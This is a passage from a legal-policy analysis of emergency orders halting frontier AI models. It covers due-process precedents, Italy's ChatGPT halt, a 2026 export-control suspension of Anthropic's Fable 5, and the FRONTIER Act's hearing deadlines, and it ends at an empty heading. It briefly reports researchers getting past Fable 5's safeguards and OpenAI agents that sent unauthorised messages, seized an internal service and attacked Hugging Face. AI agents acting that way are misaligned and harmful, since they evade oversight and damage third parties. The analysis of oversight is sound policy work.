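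Turning Tide also argued that the DEA's reasoning was circular, since the DEA wanted to revoke the registration because the state had suspended the business, but the state had acted because of the DEA's emergency order. The same could happen in AI if a halt led another government to ban a model and the regulator then cited the ban as a reason to make the halt permanent.

The DEA issued 59 immediate suspensions in fiscal 2011 but only six in fiscal 2017, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported in September 2019. The Office gave decision times only for cases in which the holder could keep operating. In those cases, the Administrator's stage took an average of 440 days in fiscal 2011 and 103 days in fiscal 2017, though the 2017 average is based on only four cases.

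A lawsuit by Cardinal Health, a large drug wholesaler, may be one reason for the decline. According to Judge Walton's opinion in *Cardinal Health, Inc. v. Holder*, the DEA suspended the company's distribution centre in Lakeland, Florida, on February 2, 2012. Walton blocked the suspension the next day because he couldn't tell from the government's evidence why the danger was imminent. The DEA brought more evidence to a hearing on February 29, and he let the suspension take effect.

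According to the Inspector General's report, the judge would have ruled for the DEA at the start if the agency had shown him all its evidence. A DEA manager involved in the case said that suspensions began to "slow down" afterwards. The slowdown may also have had other causes, since a large operation against Florida clinics had just ended.

A frontier developer could go to court as quickly as Cardinal did. If a judge blocked an order halting a 90-day training run for 26 days, as in the Cardinal case, more than a quarter of the run would go ahead while the regulator improved its evidence. An emergency power lets the regulator act without a prior hearing before its own judges, but the regulator may face a short hearing in federal court almost immediately.

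### How long the Constitution lets the holder wait

New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him based on the test, without a prior hearing. But New York's law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could easily have served the whole suspension before the state had to prove its case.

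The Court held that this violated due process. It reasoned that once a suspension has begun, the trainer badly needs a quick answer and the state has "little or no" interest in an appreciable delay. An AI law that allowed a two-week halt based on a test result would need to offer a hearing within about those two weeks. Drug tests for horses are also much better established than tests of a model's hacking skills, so a court might want stronger evidence before accepting the halt at all.

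Banking law shows how long a wait can be acceptable. In 1974, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, suspended an Illinois bank president who had been charged with fraud. A court ruled in 1976 that he was entitled to a prompt hearing after the suspension. Congress responded in 1978 with deadlines that entitle a suspended official to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court examined these deadlines in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988).

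The district court in *Mallen v. Federal Deposit* had found this too slow. It calculated that the FDIC could take up to 95 days under its own rules, whereas a criminal trial must normally start within 70. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and accepted even the full 90 days the statute allowed. It noted that the official also had an interest in a decision made without "excessive haste".

The Court weighed the harm from the delay, the government's reasons for it, and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. A grand jury had already found enough evidence to charge Mallen, so the suspension was unlikely to be baseless, and the charges had already damaged his reputation. Because the judgment relied on these facts, it does not establish that a 90-day delay is lawful after every emergency order.

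An AI regulator would have no grand jury finding to rely on, and the halt itself would cause most of the harm to the developer. Both points suggest the developer should get a decision sooner than Mallen did. The regulator could reduce the risk of a mistake by having independent experts confirm the evidence before it issued the order. This would use some of the warning time, but a panel that only had to check a log of an agent's break-in might finish in a day or two.

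### What a slow hearing would cost a developer

In the earlier illustration, a developer trains a model for 90 days and releases it on day 120. Suppose a regulator halts the run on day 45, and the developer eventually wins and resumes from its last saved copy without losing any work. The table shows the new release date for different lengths of case. The last column uses Epoch's growth rates for chips and algorithms to estimate how much more useful computation a dollar would buy at the end of the halt than at the start. A rival that began a new run on the day the halt ended would have this advantage.

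| Length of halt | Comparable to | New release date | Computation per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | FAA, ruling on the emergency | Day 127 | 1.03 times |
| 62 days | FAA, final decision | Day 182 | 1.27 times |
| 90 days | Limit accepted in *Mallen* | Day 210 | 1.41 times |
| 180 days | DEA's goal | Day 300 | 2.0 times |
| 459 days | DEA's average in 2012 | Day 579 | 5.8 times |

A wrongful seven-day halt would be a nuisance. OpenAI stopped its own training for 11 days in September, so developers can survive a pause of that length. The FRONTIER Act, a recent bill on frontier AI, provides for a hearing within 30 days, which is close to the FAA's timetable for the judge's decision.

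Even a 62-day delay is damaging, because it is more than two-thirds the length of the run and longer than the seven weeks a leading model typically stays in first place. After 180 days, the best open-weight models would probably have caught up, since they trail the closed ones by about four months.

A developer that won after 459 days would gain almost nothing, because by then it would have replaced the halted model or fallen far behind. The emergency order would in practice have decided the case, even though the regulator issued it on preliminary evidence and turned out to be wrong.

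These costs depend on how much the order covers. If it stopped a single model, the developer could use the same computers for another and would lose much less. An order against all frontier training, like the one that might have prevented the September incident, would remove that option.

A developer facing a year's wait might also accept terms it considered unjustified. The DEA started 505 cases from 2008 to 2012 but issued only 178 final decisions in those years, and settlements account for part of the difference. Many of those settlements may have been fair, but a company that can't wait that long has a weak bargaining position, and if it settles, the regulator never finds out whether its own evidence was good enough.

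Slow hearings can hurt the public too. The pharmacy in the 2006 case got its registration back because the DEA had taken too long, regardless of whether the pharmacy was dangerous. If a court lifted a halt on AI training for the same reason, the developer could resume training a model that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

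## AI services switched off without a hearing: ChatGPT in Italy and Claude Fable 5

Governments have already switched off leading AI services without a prior hearing. Italy's data protection authority switched off OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in March 2023, and the US Commerce Department switched off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In both cases the service returned within a month, after the company negotiated with officials and changed its product.

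### Italy: four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their credit cards. The Italian authority, known as the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and opened an investigation, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

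Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy until the investigation was complete. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. An English translation of the order, Garante Privacy (2023), lists four main problems, which do not include the bug that started the investigation. They are that OpenAI did not tell people it had collected their data, that it had no legal basis for training on the data, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing kept out children under 13.

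The president signed the order alone, which the Garante's rules allow when a case is too urgent to wait for the board. The order would have lapsed unless the board ratified it at its next meeting, due within 30 days. The board ratified it on April 8.

The Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino objected, in a message quoted by Benedetto (2023), that the order gave no reason for such urgency. His objection was reasonable, because ChatGPT had been public for 120 days and OpenAI had already trained the models behind it. A halt could not undo that training, though it could prevent further harm, such as unsuitable answers to children.

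The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate. On April 5, OpenAI's top managers met the Garante's board by video. OpenAI therefore got an informal hearing after the halt, six days after the order and three days before the board voted on it.

The board then set nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by April 30, including a public notice about training data, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. It had longer for the other two, a plan for stronger age verification and an information campaign. On April 28, OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the seven conditions. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service returned that day, 29 days after the order.

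ChatGPT returned to Italy before OpenAI had fully solved one of the problems. The Garante wanted people to be able to correct false statements that ChatGPT made about them, or to have their data erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it was still researching correction and offered a form for erasure requests. A formal hearing on whether a language model can correct a fact about a person could easily have taken longer than the four weeks ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy.

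### The full Italian case

The investigation continued after ChatGPT returned. The Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged violations on January 26, 2024, and held a hearing on April 11, 2024, more than a year after the halt. On November 2, 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The full case took 583 days, about 20 times as long as it took to negotiate the service's return.

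OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome. In March 2025, the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on March 18, 2026, it annulled the whole decision. Under EU data protection law, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where that base is. The Irish authority took on this role for OpenAI on February 15, 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its formal case. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish authority (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

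The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). The day after the ruling, the Garante was still waiting for the court's reasons before considering an appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

A long case gives a company time to change the facts that give the regulator its authority. OpenAI may have had ordinary business reasons for opening an Irish office, but doing so ended the Italian case. An AI developer facing a long hearing could move a training run to a data centre abroad.

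The ruling did not affect the 2023 halt. The court noted that even an authority without the leading role can take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people. The Garante could therefore still issue an emergency order in such a case, but it could not go on to impose a fine.

Cross-Border Data Forum argues that the halt led to product changes within weeks, while the fine did not stand. But most of the changes were easy to make, such as adding a notice, a form and a question about age. Removing a dangerous skill from a model would be much harder, so a regulator should not expect every AI halt to end in four weeks.

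A regulator can also ask a court for a quick halt. In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority urgently asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. The regulator did not have to hold its own hearing, and the dispute took less time than many training runs.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

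On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, arguing that a narrow bypass did not justify such a broad step. This exchange is the closest Anthropic is known to have come to a prior hearing.

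At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban included the company's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

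Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and the order applied immediately. An IP address shows roughly where someone is, but not their citizenship. Many people also reached the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee might use a restricted model through an internal tool or an automated agent without logging in to Anthropic's service.

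On June 26, the Commerce Department let about 100 US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials could check a short list of organisations, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

### Why export law required no hearing

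The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that showing a controlled item to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States.

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts decisions under the export-control statute from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers the Act's rules for trial-type hearings, its requirement to give a licence holder notice and a chance to comply, and its provisions on review by the courts. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the statute allows, but these claims are harder to win than an ordinary claim that the evidence was weak.

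A pilot who loses a certificate under an emergency order can expect a ruling on whether there was an emergency within about a week, but Anthropic had no comparable deadline. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the government's "fastest and least answerable instrument". The White House had chosen a voluntary system of pre-release review only ten days earlier.

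It is unclear whether the law allowed this use of the power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals from every country. The department also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology. It could not rely on an existing listing for model weights because in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created one.

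The main legal dispute is whether a model's answer to a prompt "releases" the model's technology. A user sees the answer but never the weights or the code. According to Harvard Law Review, the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules on exports inside the country also exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

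The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned about this. The export lawyer Loveless (2026) adds in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal authority plausible but the facts "murky" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

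Even if the government's reading is correct, export controls are an unreliable way to stop a training run. US citizens and permanent residents could continue a run on American computers without exporting anything. An order could bar foreign engineers from the weights, which would delay some developers a lot and others very little. Export controls also generally don't apply to software that anyone can download, so they would be a poor way to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights.

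The directive took Fable 5 off the market only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A developer that had already checked its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans. If the danger also came from American users, or from the model's own behaviour in training, the order would then have left much of that danger in place.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every model it tested could also write the code that exploited one of them, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

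If these results are right, the halt blocked almost nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot to gain from this result. The tests also covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and someone with more time might have used the same method to get more dangerous help.

Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own tests, because the same department issued the order, but the report of the finding still comes from Anthropic.

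The government said little in public beyond citing national security, but its concern was understandable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities in Fable 5. A major technology company had just reported getting past those safeguards, and officials could not be sure on June 12 that the gap in them was as small as Anthropic said.

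They also lacked a clear standard for when the models could return. According to Lau and colleagues, White House officials first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The government eventually lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

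Critics focused on this lack of rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute asks whether the government could switch off a model every time someone finds a vulnerability, and also expresses concern about political motives.

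The lack of a standard would also have made a hearing slower. Unlike the flubendiamide judge, a judge in the Fable 5 case would have had no agreed condition to apply and would first have had to decide how much protection was enough. Experts could have argued about that for months.

### Congress and the lawsuit

A bipartisan group of four House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for the legal basis of the order and a date for restoring access. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls in Bipartisan Letter* (2026) dates the letter to June 18, six days after the directive. Although such a letter can embarrass a department, it can't lift an order.

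The first known legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a company with developers in Canada that had built its product around Fable 5. It sued in a federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also wanted its access back while the case continued (Mealey's, *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored*, 2026).

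The controls ended seven days later, and no court appears to have ruled on them by then. Lau and colleagues, writing on July 1, describe the lawsuit but mention no decision. A judge could have acted in that time, as one did within a day for Cardinal Health. But Cardinal was challenging its own suspension, while Legion had to challenge an order addressed to someone else. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on June 16.

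An order that lasts less than three weeks may therefore end before a court can decide whether it was legal. The government could later issue a similar order, which could also end before a court ruled. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic did not keep its commitments.

After such a directive, officials may be able to restrict a model just by asking. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the White House because officials had asked it to. OpenAI had not planned the limit, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a leaked memo that this was not the company's preferred approach. When a company accepts such a limit voluntarily, a customer like Legion has no order to challenge in court.

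### What a two-week prior hearing would have changed

The table shows the number of days since each order. The Italian case had a formal hearing and a final decision, but the American one ended without either.

| Step | ChatGPT in Italy | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Some users regain access | Day 29 | Day 14 (Mythos 5) |
| The public regains access | Day 29 | Day 19 (Fable 5) |
| Formal hearing | Day 378 | None |
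| Final decision | Day 583 | None |
| Court annuls the final decision | Day 1,084 | None |

Anthropic says it spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and other partners, including Amazon. It also trained the new filter in that time. Those two weeks are the best available measurement of how long a technical dispute about a released model takes when both sides want to settle it. A contested hearing would probably take longer.

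If the government had instead begun a 14-day prior hearing on June 12, Fable 5 would have stayed available until at least June 26, with a bypass that Amazon, the government and Anthropic already knew about. Anyone else who found the bypass could have used it immediately, so this case had no single deadline for a halt, and each extra day would have added some risk.

Those 14 days would have added almost no danger if Anthropic was right about the weaker models, but they could have been very dangerous if the bypass could have unlocked much more than Amazon found. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only three days. A hearing would also have had to be closed, because attackers could have learned the method from a public one.

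A hearing could have spared users the 19 days without Fable 5. Legion said in its complaint, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*, that each day of the shutdown disrupted its product and left its engineers idle. Security teams that were using Mythos 5 to protect their own systems lost it for at least two weeks. An article from CEPA, a think tank, criticizes the order for hurting these defenders and for giving no warning or transition period. For Anthropic, the shutdown lasted more than a third of the time a leading model typically stays in first place.

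Whether halting first was worth the cost depends heavily on the chance that the bypass was dangerous. Suppose the shutdown cost Anthropic and its users $20 million a day, or $380 million over 19 days. If there was a 1% chance that the bypass gave attackers a serious new ability, halting first was worth the cost only if two weeks of attacks would have done more than $38 billion of damage. With a 10% chance, the figure falls to $3.8 billion. These numbers are invented, but because the result changes so much with the probability, a better estimate of the danger would have been worth a short wait.

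The halt may also have sped up the repair. Anthropic thought the bypass was harmless, but it still trained a new filter within weeks, while its newest models were earning nothing from most customers. If Fable 5 had stayed on sale during a hearing, the company would have had less reason to hurry and might have spent the two weeks defending the old filter. It had already turned down a request to withdraw the models.

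On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed its central claim, that other models could do the same work. Government testers could probably have repeated this check in a day or two by giving the same requests to GPT-5.5 and a few other models. If only Fable 5 had succeeded, the department could still have issued its order by June 14. If the others had succeeded too, officials would have had much less reason to shut down Fable 5 alone, though they would still have needed more time to find out whether the method could unlock anything worse.

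## Deadlines written for frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the June 2026 executive order and the EU AI Act

The Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline under export rules that set no deadline for giving Anthropic a hearing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the department halt a frontier model directly and would set a deadline for almost every step. The table compares the bill with a second bill, the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, and the European Union's AI Act.

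| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What officials could halt | Time before they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Proposed | Training, internal use and release | A chance to be heard, of no stated length, unless the danger is too close |
| American AI Security Act | Proposed | Release | A government review of 30 days, extendable to 60 |
| Executive order of June 2 | In force, voluntary for developers | Nothing | Up to 30 days of government access |
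| EU AI Act | Law | Availability in the EU | At least ten working days to be heard, unless the case is urgent |

### What the Commerce Secretary would have to find

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could therefore stop employees from using a saved copy of the model while its training run was paused.

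A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, help with a weapon, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending", and applies the word to the risk instead of the harm, so the Secretary could arguably act on a risk that exists today even if the harm were a year away. Pesticide law is stricter because courts ask whether serious harm is substantially likely within the few months that a suspension hearing takes.

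The $1 billion threshold could be harder to meet. On July 5, OpenAI's staff knew that agents had taken control of one internal service. A Secretary could have argued that agents able to do that might soon do far more damage elsewhere, but OpenAI could have replied that nobody outside the company had lost anything. The attack on Hugging Face, which followed within a week, caused nothing close to $1 billion in known damage.

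The power covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Of the ten models in the earlier table of training times, only Grok 3 used that much. It isn't clear whether the Secretary could act before a run passed the threshold. At a steady pace, a 90-day run like Grok 3's would pass it on about day 26, and a developer could argue that no frontier model existed until then. The Secretary could answer that the bill covers "development" and counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training such a model.

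That definition also mistakenly refers to a subsection (l), which section 2 does not have. Courts usually disregard drafting errors like this one, but a developer defending its training run would probably raise it.

### The chance to be heard before an order

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the risk was too imminent, the Secretary could skip these steps but would have to explain why in writing and let the developer try to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

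The bill sets no length for this prior hearing. A phone call on the afternoon of the order might be enough, or the Secretary might give the developer three weeks to present its own tests. Every other important step in section 8 has a set number of days, so only the hearing could extend without limit, and training would continue in the meantime.

A cautious Secretary would have reasons to allow a longer hearing, which makes a mistaken order less likely and is easier to defend in court. But the developer would know that an order was coming, and it could finish the run, have employees start using the model or publish the weights. Publication is the most serious of these because no later order could undo it.

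The exception fits that case badly because it depends on how imminent the catastrophic risk is, which isn't quite the same as whether a developer could publish the weights overnight. The Secretary could reasonably argue that the prospect of publication makes the risk imminent, but clearer wording would avoid the dispute.

### From the order to a decision

A provisional order would take effect when the developer received it. The table shows the latest date for each step after that if the developer asks for a hearing on the last possible day.

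| Day after the order | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect |
| 3 | The Secretary sends Congress a copy |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary holds the hearing and decides |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

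The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, gives 45 days as the length of a provisional order. This is a maximum, because the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if the developer applies for a hearing in time. A developer that applied on day 1 and got its decision on day 25 would no longer be under an order on day 32, unless the Secretary had issued a final order by then.

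The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding on the developer's application or, if there was none, after the ten days have passed. In the slowest case, this leaves about five days, from day 40 to day 45. Waiting until day 45 would be risky, because the developer could claim that the provisional order had lapsed that morning.

If the decision came more than five days late, the halt would end, and the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order against similar work unless the facts were materially different. The risk of losing the order would give the regulator a much stronger reason to decide on time than the DEA's 180-day goal gave that agency.

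However, the penalty for lateness could encourage developers to delay. If a developer applied on day 1, the Secretary's decision would be due by day 31, two weeks before day 45. Waiting until day 10 would cut that margin to five days. The developer could then ask for more documents and more time for its experts, knowing that a short overrun would free the model whatever the evidence showed. It would also lose several days of training by waiting, so the tactic would suit a developer that expected to lose the case.

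The hearing would be fairly informal. The bill does not call for a decision "on the record", the phrase that normally triggers formal adjudication, and the Secretary may pick any official to run it. The Secretary would have to give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Anthropic got much less in June, when officials described the evidence only verbally.

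The Secretary would also be judging their own order. A pilot who loses a certificate in an emergency can appeal to a separate agency, which must decide within 60 days, but an AI developer's case would stay inside the Commerce Department until the final order. A hearing officer who reported to the Secretary might find it hard to say that the Secretary was wrong to stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

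A second way to end an order may be quicker. Every order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The developer can apply to have the order lifted on those grounds, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If an engineer could fix the fault in a week, applying would be more useful than a hearing on whether the fault had justified the order.

### Final orders and the courts

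To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a full written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for measuring the risk, the Secretary must also apply them and attach the result. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

The bill does not give the developer a new hearing at each renewal. A developer could therefore have one hearing within 40 days and then remain under a halt for a year, able only to apply to have the order lifted or to sue.

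Courts would have no power over a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except to hear claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's position under the Act, violates the Constitution. A judge blocked the DEA's suspension of Cardinal Health within a day, but the bill would bar a similar lawsuit over weak evidence for up to 45 days. If the provisional order lapsed without a final order, courts might never rule on whether it was lawful.

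After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have ten days to set a schedule. The halt would continue unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn the order only on limited grounds, for example because it was arbitrary or contrary to law. A developer that lost its hearing over a disputed test result would therefore have trouble winning in court.

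The deadlines look fairly safe under the Constitution, since 40 days is less than half of the 90 days the Supreme Court accepted in *Mallen*. A court would be more likely to object that section 8 has no equivalent of the grand jury's finding in that case.

### How much of the work an order would cover

An order would have to name the developer and the model, but it would also cover any version made by changing the model's weights and, by default, any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. These rules would close some of the gaps described earlier, since a developer could not resume with a fine-tuned copy under a new name.

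The Secretary could also limit an order to certain users or purposes, or to work without specified safeguards, instead of requiring a complete halt. In July, for example, an order could have stopped OpenAI's hacking tests and allowed the rest of its training to continue. A narrow order harms the developer less if it is mistaken, so it is easier to justify before a hearing.

To prevent the September incident, the Secretary would have needed to name several OpenAI models and show that each presented a catastrophic risk. The bill allows one order to cover more than one model, but it doesn't let the Secretary respond to one company's failure by stopping all frontier training in which agents use tools.

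A developer that ignored an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The maximum for a single violation lasting 70 days would be $700 million, which a large developer might consider paying for an important model. The bill also allows prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations, which executives would have to serve themselves.

Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still cite another ground, such as the export of controlled technology, as they did against Fable 5.

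### The bill's timetable in the 120-day illustration

In the earlier illustration, the first grounds for concern appear on day 45 of a run, and the developer plans to release the model on day 120. If the Secretary skips the prior hearing and serves a provisional order on day 50, the developer must apply for a hearing by day 60 and gets a decision by day 90. A final order issued on day 95 would last until day 185.

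The order would prevent the release, and the hearing would end a month before the planned date. If the developer won on day 90 and went back to its last saved copy, it would lose about 40 days, so the model would come out around day 160. At Epoch's growth rates, a dollar would by then buy about 17% more useful computation than when the halt began. If the developer lost and the Secretary did not renew the final order, the halt would last 135 days, slightly more than the four months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

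The same procedure would also be short enough to use as a prior hearing here. It would take 48 days: five to open the case, 40 for the application, hearing and decision, and three for compliance. The regulator has 75 days before release. But if employees began using the model on day 90, the regulator would have only 45 days before internal use, too few to finish the procedure.

The procedure takes 48 days, so it would have been too slow to stop the OpenAI agents even if it had started when OpenAI's staff saw the first signs, about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. It would have finished in time if the developer had applied on the first day instead of the tenth, but a developer that was still free to train would have had no reason to hurry.

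### Incident reports and the 72-hour clocks

The Secretary needs evidence before beginning any of this. The bill would require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning facts that give it a reasonable belief that one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

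For some dangers, 72 hours is a long time to wait for a report. If OpenAI had used the full period after the July 5 incident, its report would have arrived on July 8. Even an order issued immediately, with three days for compliance, would not have taken full effect until July 11, the day the attack began.

OpenAI might not have had to report, because the bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident but doesn't define it. Agents taking over an internal service would probably qualify, but agents exchanging unauthorised messages might not. Without a report, the department would have missed the May evidence, the only sign that came early enough for even a short hearing.

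The second source of evidence is an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department would license to assess a developer's safety work. The organisation could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine internal use as well as released models. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

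The 72 hours start when the verifier makes its determination, so they don't limit how long the verifier takes to reach it. A verifier could study a strange test result for a month and still refer the case on time. If a verifier instead decides that an earlier clean report no longer holds, it has seven days to say so. The developer and the verifier then have up to 21 days to exchange plans and opinions and send them to the department.

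A developer would need a verifier only if it and its affiliates had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A company that had spent $12 billion on AI but had only $1 billion in revenue would be exempt. The Secretary could still halt its model, but would have to rely on the company's own reports or a tip to learn of a reason to do so.

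Verifiers might also hesitate to make a referral, because the developer hires them and could lose months of work as a result. The bill protects a verifier from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models it assessed, but that immunity doesn't explicitly cover a developer's losses from a mistaken referral. A developer's lawsuit over those losses would be weak, since the law would have required the referral. A verifier that missed real dangers could also lose its licence, but its legal protection is still clearer if it makes no referral.

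Employees are a third possible source. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that any member of the public could report an incident confidentially to the department, but that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft. A worker at OpenAI who saw the agents' messages in May could have reported them and then lost their job. Since nobody outside the company knew anything before the attack, the lack of these protections could easily delay the regulator more than a slow hearing would.

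The department also needs people who can understand the evidence. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the Act creates the Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions, though this official would have to write the rules, license the verifiers and review incident reports. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an order. With OpenAI's cooperation, three researchers took about four weeks to publish a limited account of the July attack. An understaffed office would have 30 days to prepare its evidence, hear the developer's objections and decide.

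These parts would start at different times. The emergency power has no delayed start date, but the department would have 180 days to set up incident reporting and write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have up to a year to hire a verifier, counted from the first suitable licence. For perhaps 18 months after the bill became law, the Secretary could halt a model but would have no verifier to warn of danger.

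### The bill's prospects

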